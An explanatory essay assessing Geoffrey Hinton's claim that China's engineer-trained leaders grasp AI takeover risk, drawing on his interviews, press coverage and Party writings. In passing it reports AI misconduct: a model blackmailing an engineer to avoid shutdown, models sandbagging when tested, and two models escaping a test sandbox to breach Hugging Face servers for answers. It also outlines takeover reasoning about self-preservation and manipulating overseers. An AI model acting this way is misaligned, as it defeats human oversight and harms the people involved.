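# Geoffrey Hinton's claim that China's engineer-trained leaders understand the risk of AI takeover

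## What did Hinton say about China's leaders, and when?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern artificial intelligence. He spent most of his career on neural networks, programs that learn from data by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, an idea he took from the brain. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a short interview for Scientific American, Callaway (2026) describes this work as the foundation of today's machine learning. The work won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 and has since spent much of his time warning the public about AI.

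Since the autumn of 2025, Hinton has said that China's leaders, many of them engineers, understand the danger of AI taking over better than American politicians do. He usually also predicts that rival governments will work together to prevent it. Either claim could be true without the other. Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still refuse to share anything with Washington, and governments that understand it poorly could still cooperate out of caution.

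The comparison concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems more capable than people gain power and people can no longer control them. Hinton has in mind superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He distinguishes takeover from misuse risk, the harm people do by using AI for bad ends, such as swaying elections with targeted propaganda or designing new nerve agents. He calls misuse the more urgent problem, but he talks more about takeover because he thinks people understand it less.

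Hinton explained to Jany Hejuan Zhao, who chairs the Chinese technology publisher TMTPost, how an AI takeover might happen. In Zhao's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he starts with AI agents, which can act in the world, for instance by spending a user's money, while an ordinary chatbot only answers. To be useful, an agent must be able to set itself sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to America first has to get to an airport. Almost any goal leads to the sub-goal of staying in existence, since an agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off. So a clever enough agent will try to protect itself even if nobody told it to. Hinton pointed to a test in which an AI model saw emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair and might shut it down, and then threatened to expose the affair.

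Hinton argued that an off switch would not help against a superintelligence, because a much smarter system could talk the person holding the switch out of using it. He concluded that people cannot make such a system unable to take over, so they will have to make it not want to. A method for doing that is a safety technique, distinct from methods for making AI more capable.

### Shanghai, July 2025

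Hinton travelled to Shanghai in July 2025 for the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event backed by the Chinese state. Before his speech, he took part in the fourth International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of scientists, and signed its joint statement with more than 20 other experts, according to *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025).

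On 24 July Hinton and a group of other experts met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's official account, *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and spoke of building a governance framework to steer it in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. The visitors praised Shanghai's progress in innovation and AI governance, and hoped for stronger global cooperation.

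The notice uses the usual language of such occasions. It does not mention superintelligence or AI escaping human control, so it cannot confirm what Hinton later told interviewers about a conversation with a senior Chinese official. It is also only weak evidence against his account, since a notice of a few short paragraphs would leave out most of any conversation.

Two days later, on 26 July, Hinton gave a keynote speech on AI takeover, titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" He said AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people set for them, and will seek more control to do both. He thought nobody should count on turning the systems off, because AI would be able to manipulate people as easily as an adult manipulates a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone with a pet tiger cub, who can either train it never to attack or get rid of it,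 and said that getting rid of AI is not an option.

Jin and Qian report no remark by Hinton about the education of China's leaders, either in his speech or in their separate interview with him at the conference. In the interview, he said that any country that found a good way to prevent takeover would happily share it with the others. On the day of the speech, he also held a public dialogue with Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) places that dialogue in a session on AI and the sciences and does not mention engineers in government.

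In Shanghai, Hinton warned his Chinese hosts about the risk of AI takeover. Later, in interviews from September onwards, he praised China's engineer-trained leaders for understanding that risk. He said this first to a British newspaper.

### The interviews of autumn 2025

The Financial Times interviewed Hinton in early September 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his forecast from the interview that AI would bring massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits. Chang and Hsiao covered his remarks about China in *AI guru warns superintelligence could endanger humanity; praises China's AI governance*, a short piece for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES.

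In their paraphrase, Hinton criticised Western governments, especially the United States, for regulating AI too little. He commended China's political leaders for their engineering backgrounds and for a more robust approach to governing AI. He said many Chinese officials have a deeper understanding of AI's threat to human survival, and cited as support his invitations to Shanghai, where he had joined discussions of the danger.

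In September, Hinton was already saying that China's engineer-trained leaders understood the risk better, and he was citing his visit as evidence. The praise for Chinese governance goes further than what he told Stewart and Zhao that autumn, when he talked about what China's leaders understand and hardly mentioned the rules they have made. Chang and Hsiao chose the words, and some of the emphasis may be theirs.

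Hinton's fullest version of the claim came on 9 October 2025, on *The Weekly Show*, a podcast hosted by the American comedian Jon Stewart. Stewart brought up China, describing it as an authoritarian competitor that seemed to have more controls on AI than the United States. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), Hinton replied that he had recently gone to China and spoken with a member of the Politburo, the 24 senior officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, who Hinton said control China. He said the member had done a postdoc in engineering at Imperial College London and spoke good English. Hinton added that a lot of China's leaders are engineers, and said, "They understand this stuff much better than a bunch of lawyers."

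A third party made the transcript, and it contains some errors. For example, it attributes to Hinton several lines of banter after the interview that plainly belong to Stewart's producers. The exchange on China is straightforward question and answer, with no sign of similar misattribution.

Stewart then asked whether Hinton had come away more fearful, or thinking that the Chinese were being more reasonable about guardrails. Hinton did not quite answer the part about guardrails. He distinguished the risk of bad actors misusing AI from the risk of AI itself becoming a bad actor, and said he "came out more optimistic" about the second. He said Chinese leaders "understand that risk in a way American politicians don't", because they see that AI is going to become more intelligent than people and that someone has to think about what will stop it taking over. He said the Politburo member he spoke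 to understood this very well.

Hinton generalizes from one official to China's whole leadership. He describes a single conversation and quotes none of the official's words. The official spoke English and had trained in London, which must have made him unusually easy for a British-born scientist to talk to. Hinton's only evidence about the other leaders is their training in engineering or natural science. He assumes that technocrats with this background will understand the risk from superintelligence faster than lawyers will.

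Hinton did not treat an engineering degree as necessary for understanding the risk. He told Stewart that European leaders also understand the threat of AI taking over, and did not say what they had studied. When Stewart joked about elderly senators who had no idea what AI was, Hinton said they were "not so bad" and that Bernie Sanders, whom he had recently talked to, was getting the idea.

Hinton did not name the official. Chen Jining is the obvious candidate, because he holds the top party post in Shanghai and Hinton met him there that July, but this is an inference. The Shanghai Municipal Government's notice of the meeting identifies Chen only as party secretary and does not mention Imperial College or a seat on the Politburo. It also describes a group reception, while Hinton's story sounds more like a conversation between two people. Both descriptions could easily fit the same afternoon,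 but Hinton could also have met another senior official on the trip.

In the same interview, Hinton was pessimistic about the misuse of AI, and he did not say that the visit had reassured him about it. He said countries will not work together to resist AI interference in elections because "they're all doing it to each other", including the United States. Shortly before discussing China, he had also said that the moment called for strong democratic governments that cooperate on regulation, and had complained that the world was moving fast towards authoritarian ones, so he was not recommending China's political system.

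Hinton also described China's AI start-ups as aggressive and full of people keen to make a lot of money, and said the government lets the winners emerge from competition. An official can understand the danger of AI takeover very well and still preside over an unrestrained industry.

Hinton said Europe and China together should lead an international effort against AI takeover. He ruled out the United States for another three and a half years, roughly the time left in Donald Trump's term as president.

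Hinton most plainly attributed the Chinese leaders' understanding of AI to their engineering backgrounds in his interview with Zhao for the 2025 T-EDGE conference. Zhao published it on 30 December 2025, but the conversation took place at least a few weeks earlier, because Hinton gives his age as 77 and he turned 78 early that month. After saying that Trump was impossible to collaborate with, Hinton said the Chinese leadership is far more likely to have a good understanding of AI and of the existential threat, "because a lot of the leadership are engineers." He had mentioned both the engineering and the understanding to Stewart, but without saying that one explained the other.

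Between those two items he put a third, that Chinese leaders are more likely to understand that AI really does understand what it is saying. Hinton's view that AI has this understanding is contested. Earlier in the same conversation he told Zhao that most people think AI systems do not really understand anything, and that these people are "just wrong". So he is partly crediting China's leaders with sharing his opinion, which is different from understanding a risk. A politician could doubt that chatbots understand language and still worry a great deal about losing control of later AI systems.

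The version he gave Zhao is also more tentative. "Far more likely" is a statement about odds, and he did not support it with the story of the Politburo member. He said China "could maybe be" a very important partner in a collaboration with some European countries and perhaps Singapore and South Korea, and that the United States might join later. He again separated takeover from misuse, telling his Chinese interviewer that a government that controls AI finds it very easy to suppress political dissent, and that this was true of both the United States and China.

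### Later versions, 2026

In January 2026 Hinton praised China's leaders again, on different grounds, when speaking to Paddy O'Connell of the BBC programme *Newsnight*. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unsigned summary dated 20 January, he said that the Chinese leadership worries about the people AI will put out of work and sees them as its responsibility, while American companies treat the workers they dismiss as the government's problem. He also said again that he expected China and the United States to cooperate against AI takeover while competing over nearly everything else.

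On *Newsnight*, Hinton praised the Chinese leadership's sense of obligation to the unemployed, which a government could have without any technical understanding. The summary does not mention engineers when it discusses China, so the interview is weak evidence that he has kept repeating the claim about them. It does show that his good opinion of China's leaders, at least compared with America's, had extended beyond the subject of takeover.

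Hinton sounded more urgent in November 2026, when he appeared on *Firing Line*, an interview programme on the American public broadcaster PBS. Chang and Hsiao had reported in 2025 that he expected AI to surpass human intelligence within five to twenty years, and on *Newsnight* he had estimated about ten. Now he told the host, Margaret Hoover, that people inside the large technology companies feared superintelligence could arrive within the next few years. He called it absurd that the federal government had proposed letting AI companies regulate themselves. He said politicians were busy with bias, jobs and taxes, which he considered important, but had not really understood the threat that AI might replace people and take over.

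These remarks come from 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview that the news site Guancha published on 21 November. The title, printed in quotation marks, translates as "China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's". That is broader than what Hinton told Stewart, when he expressed optimism about a single AI risk and compared engineers with lawyers. Because an editor chose the line and a translator worded it, the title is poor evidence of how far Hinton himself had widened the claim.

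## How was the claim reported, and who has disputed it?

Hinton first made this claim in September 2025, so it does not appear in Chinese outlets' coverage of his visit that July. Those outlets reported his comparison of AI to a tiger cub and his call for cooperation. Some later retellings of the claim go well beyond his recorded words.

### Coverage of the Shanghai visit

The Shanghai government's English website carried *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025), an article from the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The newspaper focused mainly on the guests, counting 12 winners of honours such as the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. It reported Hinton's remarks below those of China's premier, Li Qiang, and France's special envoy for AI.

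China Daily's report of what he said is careful. It keeps his hedge when it quotes him as saying that the techniques for training a benevolent AI "may be moderately independent" of those for making AI smarter, a point his prediction of cooperation depends on. Its paraphrase of his views on misuse is milder than what he said later. The newspaper reported that he did not expect countries to collaborate "at all times" against dangerous uses of AI, but in October he told Jon Stewart flatly that they would not collaborate over election interference. The reporter may have softened the remark, or Hinton may have been being polite to his hosts.

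The commercial technology site Pandaily was more enthusiastic. Its article *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes a standing ovation at a panel discussion and a 77-year-old who stood through his whole address because back trouble makes it almost impossible for him to sit. The writer adds their own observation that Hinton's calls "align with" the governance plans officials had announced at the opening ceremony. The article also puts quotation marks around "benevolent and controllable" when describing the kind of AI Hinton wanted countries to work towards. "Controllable" is hard to reconcile with his speech, in which he offered benevolence as a substitute for control.

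*As AI Booms, China Proposes Global Governance Body for Ethical Oversight*, an article in the Shanghai outlet Sixth Tone, quoted Hinton's tiger warning immediately after Li's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It then turned to companies with "AI for Good" products, including a video generator that a stay-at-home mother uses to make clips for children's songs. Placing the warning after the proposal makes it an argument for Li's organization, which Hinton does not mention in the quoted passage.

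The Chinese outlets Pandaily and Sixth Tone prominently reported Hinton's alarm about AI takeover and presented it as a reason to support what Beijing was proposing that week.

### From the Financial Times interview to the headlines

Many readers learned of the claim about engineers second-hand, through short write-ups of Hinton's September interview with the Financial Times. The phrase "praises China's AI governance" in the DIGITIMES headline is an editor's wording. In the article, Chang and Hsiao never quote Hinton or name a Chinese law or regulation that he approved of.

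The Italian cybersecurity site Red Hot Cyber went further in its headline for *Geoffrey Hinton's shocking revelations* (2025), which ends "Better to trust China than Zuckerberg!" Hinton does not say this anywhere in the article. When the interviewer asked whether he could believe in China's desire to safeguard the interests of all humanity, he responded by asking "Can you trust the United States?" and whether one could trust Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. The natural reading is that he thought none of them had earned much trust, whereas the headline ranks China above Zuckerberg.

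Chang and Hsiao's paraphrase of Hinton helps to explain the exchange. They write that he suggested one country's success in managing the danger could set a precedent for the others, whatever people thought of that country's intentions. If he meant that, his argument did not depend on trusting China, because a working safety technique would be useful to everyone even if its inventors developed it for selfish reasons.

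Silvia Felici's Red Hot Cyber article also included her own opinions. She attributed the interviewer's question to "usual Western arrogance and prejudice", a phrase that is not Hinton's. She also wrote, without quoting him, that he considered it unfounded to think China puts technological development ahead of safety. That is a much broader claim than the one he made to Stewart. He also told Stewart that Chinese start-ups were very aggressive.

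Felici's article also put "raising a tiger to cause trouble" in quotation marks, as something Hinton had warned about in Shanghai. According to Pandaily, Chinese reporters used an idiom with almost exactly that meaning, *yang hu wei huan*, to sum up his speech. Felici, or a source she relied on, probably mistook the reporters' summary for Hinton's own words.

Even so, her account agrees with Chang and Hsiao's on the central point. According to both, Hinton told the Financial Times that Chinese officials take the danger more seriously, and he connected this with their technical training. Since both accounts draw on one interview, their agreement is decent evidence that he said something like this there, but it is not evidence that he was right.

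### The Guancha headline

At least two large Chinese web portals carried Guancha's version of the *Firing Line* interview. On ifeng, 观察者网's headline quoted the line that China's understanding of AI is much deeper than the US government's, without naming a speaker. 网易's *"AI教父"杰弗里·辛顿：中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), the same article on NetEase, drops the quotation marks around the line and puts Hinton's name and a colon before it. Readers of either headline would take the translator's sentence for Hinton's own.

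The headline stretches Hinton's remark about a single risk to AI in general. It also compares China as a whole with a government, while Hinton had compared groups of politicians. The headline's wording would also cover building AI, where Hinton told Stewart that the United States was still ahead, though by less than it thought and not for long.

The interview gives more support to the American half of the comparison. In the translation by Guancha (观察者网), Hinton tells the host, Margaret Hoover, that AI in the United States is basically unregulated. Guancha also printed his warnings about takeover at length, so anyone who read past the headline would have found an alarming interview.

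Beijing has been less welcoming to such warnings when they came with calls to slow AI. Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and seen the calls as an attempt to hold China back. Hinton compliments China's leaders without asking anything of them, which makes his claim easier for a Chinese editor to put in a headline.

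### Who has answered Hinton?

Few people seem to have responded to the claim directly, and the clearest challenges came from Hinton's interviewers. Stewart did not dispute the comparison between engineers and lawyers, but he objected to the prediction of cooperation. In The Singju Post's transcript, he asks what convinces Hinton of this, given that China wants to dominate economically and militarily. Stewart expected every country to see AI as a way to become more competitive. He compared this with nuclear weapons, where the countries that have them cooperate a little and everybody else tries to get them.

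Hinton largely agreed. He said it would be like that for methods of making AI smarter, but repeated that countries would still share methods of making AI not want to take over. Stewart had also wondered how anyone could know whether a seemingly harmless model really was harmless. Hinton replied that AI systems already pretend to be dumber than they are when people test them, which makes this even harder to know. He did not say how one government could convince another that its safety technique worked.

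The Financial Times interviewer also challenged Hinton by asking about trusting China, but that question concerned the government's intentions rather than its understanding. A government can fully understand a danger and still care mainly about its own survival. Hinton did not dispute that in his reply about Zuckerberg.

Other named critics have disputed Hinton's broader views on AI rather than his claim about China's leaders. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions about AI in the autumn of 2026, and *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's response. On *Firing Line*, Hoover put to Hinton the view of Fei-Fei Li, a leading researcher in computer vision, that talk of human extinction is overhyped and a poor basis for policy. If Li is right, Chinese leaders who share Hinton's fear are also mistaken, and his praise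 for their understanding is misplaced.

The claim has also received little support. Felici repeated it approvingly, without adding evidence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, told the Shanghai conference that the loss of control over self-improving AI was a problem for all humanity and that "every nation must come to the table", according to Pandaily. Schmidt was urging governments to cooperate, not predicting that they would, and he spoke more than a month before Hinton praised the engineers.

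Much of the recent writing about Beijing's views on AI is general commentary. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson consulted a dozen experts because so many people in the AI industry were defending strategies based on a China they admitted they did not understand. In *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. The blogger jacquesthibs, in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), reported that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, saw unusually strong language on existential risk in a Communist Party journal that November. Sheehan's comment lends some support to Hinton's claim and Thorbecke's column gives some reason to doubt it, though neither was responding to him.

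### One conversation with a host

The main objection to the claim is that Hinton relies largely on one conversation with a senior official, who was receiving a famous guest in a week when Beijing was promoting its AI diplomacy. Li proposed a world AI organization on the day of Hinton's speech, and the government tentatively planned to put its headquarters in Shanghai, as Geopolitechs (2025) noted. If the official was Chen Jining, the city's party secretary, he had a local as well as a national reason to leave a Nobel laureate with a good impression. The conference has since become more important to Beijing. Xi Jinping himself gave a keynote there in 2026, which *Nathan Goes to China #3*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, lists among its primary documents.

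The conversation could be misleading even if the official was sincere. An English-speaking engineer who was willing to spend time with a visiting scientist was likely to be among the Politburo's best-informed members, rather than a typical one. Hinton then compared him with American politicians in general. A fairer comparison would be with an American politician who had also talked with Hinton, such as Bernie Sanders, who made a fairly good impression.

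When Hoover asked him about Li, Hinton contrasted experts who had given something up to warn the public with people who own AI companies and want no regulation, and asked which of them had the vested interest. This test for conflicting testimony can sensibly be applied to the official in Shanghai too, who gave up nothing by agreeing with his guest about a danger that both of them placed in the future.

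The best reply is that Hinton was in a good position to judge whether the official followed the argument. He has been explaining neural networks to students, colleagues and journalists for decades, and must have met many people who nodded politely without understanding. The argument about AI takeover also has several steps, and someone who had only memorised the conclusion would probably struggle once the conversation went beyond what he had prepared. If Hinton thought the official understood it very well, he was probably right.

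Hinton's assessment deserves some weight because it is evidence that one member of a 24-member body grasps the problem, which a notice from the city government could never have shown. But Hinton is qualified to judge only whether the official understood the argument. A capable official with a briefing paper can follow an argument, and even improve on it, without believing the conclusion or changing any budget because of it. Hinton also couldn't learn from this man what the other 23 members thought. Outsiders would learn more from one good question quoted in the official's own words than from Hinton's general praise.

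A second possible reply, that the organisers gave Hinton a prominent place on their programme, is fair but inconclusive. A government interested only in selling AI could have found a speaker who didn't warn that AI may take over. But Hinton's remedy was international cooperation, and Li was proposing an international organization the same day. Officials who feared a takeover would have had reason to invite him, and so would officials who only wanted a distinguished foreigner to argue for global governance.

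## Do China's leaders understand the risk, and is engineering training the reason?

Besides Hinton's one conversation in Shanghai, the evidence on his claim includes the public biographies of China's leaders and what they and the Party's writers have said about AI. The biographies mostly support him, since many of the leaders are engineers. In the past two years, speeches and articles have often discussed the danger of AI escaping human control. They show officials naming the risk more and more openly, but officials can name a risk without understanding it. The idea that engineering training explains their understanding has the least evidence.

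### How many of the leaders are engineers?

Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua University in Beijing in the late 1970s. Nine of the 24 people who formed the Politburo in October 2022, including Xi, took a first degree in engineering. The premier, Li Qiang, studied agricultural mechanisation, and several others rose through the aerospace, nuclear and arms industries. Another member trained in medicine. Most of the rest studied subjects such as philosophy, economics, literature and history, or made their careers in the army. The Party has purged some members since then, so the exact share has changed, but Hinton was right that many of the leaders are engineers, though not most.

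Engineers used to make up a much larger share of China's leaders. The make-up of the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Politburo, has varied widely over twenty years.

| Standing Committee formed in | Members | Trained in engineering or natural science |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 9 | 9 |
| 2007 | 9 | 8 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 |
| 2017 | 7 | 1 |
| 2022 | 7 | 3 |

Hinton's picture of a country run by engineers fits the China of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, better than it fits Xi's.

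Xi also received a doctorate in law from Tsinghua in 2002. His field was Marxist theory and political education, which Chinese universities class under law, so the degree did not make him a lawyer in Hinton's sense.

Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary who received Hinton's group in July 2025, is one of the nine engineers. He earned his doctorate at Imperial College London and stayed there as a postdoc. Nobody else in the Politburo has a similar career, so he is almost certainly the official Hinton described to Jon Stewart.

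About half of US senators and roughly three in ten members of the House of Representatives have law degrees, while Congress has only a handful of engineers. But "a bunch of lawyers" is still a loose description of the American government. Donald Trump, for example, has a degree in economics.

The technology analyst Dan Wang popularised the same contrast in *Breakneck*, published in August 2025, shortly before Hinton's first remarks about engineers. Wang calls China an engineering state, which builds fast, and the United States a lawyerly society, which is better at stopping things. The book is mainly about the ability to build, and its engineers are not especially cautious. Wang's warnings include the one-child policy, which a missile scientist's population projections helped to justify, and the zero-Covid lockdowns. In both cases officials treated society as a system to optimise. Leaders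 who think this way might understand the danger of AI takeover and still be far too confident that they could engineer a solution.

### Official warnings about losing control

The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, three months before Hinton came to Shanghai. At these sessions, a specialist lectures the members and then Xi speaks. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and challenges, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. Much of the summary is about chips, software, talent and practical uses.

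"Controllable" is an old term in Chinese AI policy. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, that it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's use of the word in April 2025 is therefore poor evidence that he was thinking of AI takeover.

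China's regulators had already been more explicit. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which experts drew up in 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, included the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. This is very close to Hinton's argument about sub-goals. Version 2.0, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is not legally binding. It shows that people who advise the government know the argument, but not how many Politburo members know it.

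People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, also covered the subject in January 2026, when it published Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue on why the world is paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

Xi himself went further when he opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 and spoke of "loss of control" (*shikong*). Arcesati calls this his first known mention of the risk as specific to AI. He had used similar language at a study session in January, but about future technologies in general. He also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati takes as one possible sign that Xi worries about flaws in the models' own design.

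Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the same collection that Xi gave the passage a prominent place, whereas in the past safety usually came at the end of leaders' remarks or got a perfunctory mention in a list of other topics. Chen Zhimin (陈志敏, 2026) quotes the passage in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*. It calls for laws, monitoring and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. Immediately afterwards, Xi said that countries should together oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about foreign restrictions.

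The strongest official language came in November, in the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that in an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

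Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment specialist, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs also reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Even with that reading, the sentence is hard to interpret as anything other than a statement about existential risk, because its clauses about diverging goals and human survival are clear.

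It is far less clear how much the sentence signals about policy. It comes at the end of a paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Most of the article is about rich countries' hold on AI companies and investment, slow international rule-making, and unilateral export controls. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Qing Yuan also does not call for slowing AI down. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when showing concern about AI had diplomatic uses.

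The warning was probably deliberate, though. On 27 November the journal's website repeated it word for word in a shortened version of the article, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Editors who regretted the sentence could easily have cut it then. So by late 2026 a writer in the Party's theory journal could say that AI might threaten human survival, and Xi could speak of losing control of it. Hinton made his claim a year earlier, when much less of this was on the public record, and the later statements lend support to his view that China's leaders understand the risk.

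### Stating the risk, understanding it, acting on it

An official can repeat that AI must stay under human control without knowing why it might not. A fair test of understanding is whether someone can explain why a capable system would get out of control without being told to. Qing Yuan states the conclusion but doesn't explain the reasoning.

A less famous commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), does better. It discusses an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, two OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had inferred that material about the test might be there. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

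Zhong then explains the danger with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which turns the whole planet over to making them. The machine does this to remove obstacles to its task, not out of malice, and a strong enough system with enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. This is a sound account of the problem, and anyone who could give it unprompted would have passed Hinton's test. Zhong also blames the incident on American inattention to safety, so the essay also served as criticism of the United States. But Zhong is a commentator on a website, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether its members could give the same explanation.

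Arcesati doubts that they share the concern in this form. She writes that it is unclear from Xi's speech and other policy signals whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal carried an essay on human control of AI, which she reads as including the preservation of people's own judgment and power in a world full of AI. A society could lose these even if no machine tried to take over.

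Xi's single phrase, "loss of control", would fit Hinton's view and the view of someone who dismisses superintelligence altogether equally well. The Chinese science writer Fang Shimin (方舟子, 2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？*, calls the idea of a superintelligence wiping out humanity the result of too much science fiction. Fang also says in the essay that AI which rewrites its own code could get out of control and cause a disaster, and that this is becoming more likely.

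Other Party writing conflicts with Hinton's claim. In June 2026 the theory journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a set of essays by invited experts. One of them, Yang Jianlei, describes AI as a tool of production that extends human abilities, not a separate "mind". Yang treats panic about machines replacing people as a misconception that could lead to strategic misjudgment if uncorrected. Hinton credited China's leaders with nearly the opposite view when he told Zhao they were more likely to grasp that AI really understands what it is saying. Xi's own position is harder to classify. In July he asked how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, but he also said AI should be a trustworthy tool.

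When China's leaders worry about losing control to AI, they may have the Party's control in mind rather than humanity's. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, ties China's AI race to the need to preserve the Party's control. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an essay that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). The essay appeared just as Beijing was rejecting American talk of extinction, and it fits Thorbecke's view that misuse is Beijing's more immediate worry.

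This need not count entirely against Hinton's claim. An AI that nobody controls would be beyond the Party's control too, so leaders who guard their power so closely have an obvious motive to prevent a takeover. But they would have that motive whatever they had studied, and even if they had only a rough idea of how a takeover might happen.

The government mostly promotes the spread of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for the use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The official warnings include no comparable targets for safety. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), published on the *Qiushi* website, presents Qing Yuan's remedies, which include red lines and human control but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. It suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which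 would leave the threat to human survival for later.

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at the American company Anthropic had raised. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. But she also saw in the speech a continued commitment to open-source AI, which helps China win users abroad. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so this is an odd policy for a government whose main concern is AI takeover. Lu, writing in the same weeks, described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

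Chinese companies seem to take superintelligence less seriously still. The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that they are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they believe in AI about as capable as people but not in AI far beyond them. One blogger's impression is weak evidence, but the companies' stated plans are consistent with it. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". The companies were openly discussing this process at about the time Qing Yuan's warning about it appeared.

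The available evidence suggests that China's leaders state the risk and that some of their advisers understand it. How well the leaders themselves understand it is unknown, and they have not yet acted as if it were among their main concerns. Hinton's comparison with American politicians may still hold, because it requires only that Chinese leaders do better than a group he rates very low. The comparison is closer, though, now that Trump has said superintelligence "may be too super".

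### Does engineering training explain it?

The other politicians Hinton credits with some understanding, and Hinton himself, fit poorly with the engineering explanation. In The Singju Post's transcript, those politicians are European leaders and Bernie Sanders, who studied political science. Hinton did not say which Europeans he meant, but when he spoke, in October 2025, Keir Starmer and Friedrich Merz led the British and German governments, and both are lawyers. Hinton did not start out as an engineer either, as his first degree was in experimental psychology.

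Many people with engineering training reject the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, has an engineering degree. Zhong quotes his view that the fear of AI taking over comes largely from people projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Jensen Huang, another of Hinton's critics, is an electrical engineer. If a career spent building neural networks, or the chips they run on, does not convince someone of the risk, a chemical engineering course in the 1970s is unlikely to.

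Chinese scientists have publicly discussed the risks of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a survey of their comments, found three of them broadly reasonable about the dangers but "somewhat fuzzy" on the details. These scientists have far more reason than a Politburo member to have thought the dangers through.

Hinton's hunch still has some merit. Engineers learn to ask how a system will fail, and they are used to feedback and runaway processes. An official with that background may follow the argument about AI takeover sooner than one who thinks first about liability and precedent. But engineering training could also mislead, because engineers usually work with machines that somebody designed in detail, and neural networks aren't designed that way. Someone who instinctively expects machines to do what their builders specify will find it natural to call AI a tool,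 as Yang does.

The timing is harder for Hinton to explain. Xi has had his engineering degree since 1979, and the balance of degrees in the leadership has changed little since 2022, so engineering training cannot explain why Xi's known warnings about losing control of AI date from 2026. Lu offers a better explanation. When Chinese models lagged, Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As they approached the frontier, the problem became more pressing, and China also gained a reason to show foreign customers and governments that it shared their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, but neither reading depends on what the leaders studied.

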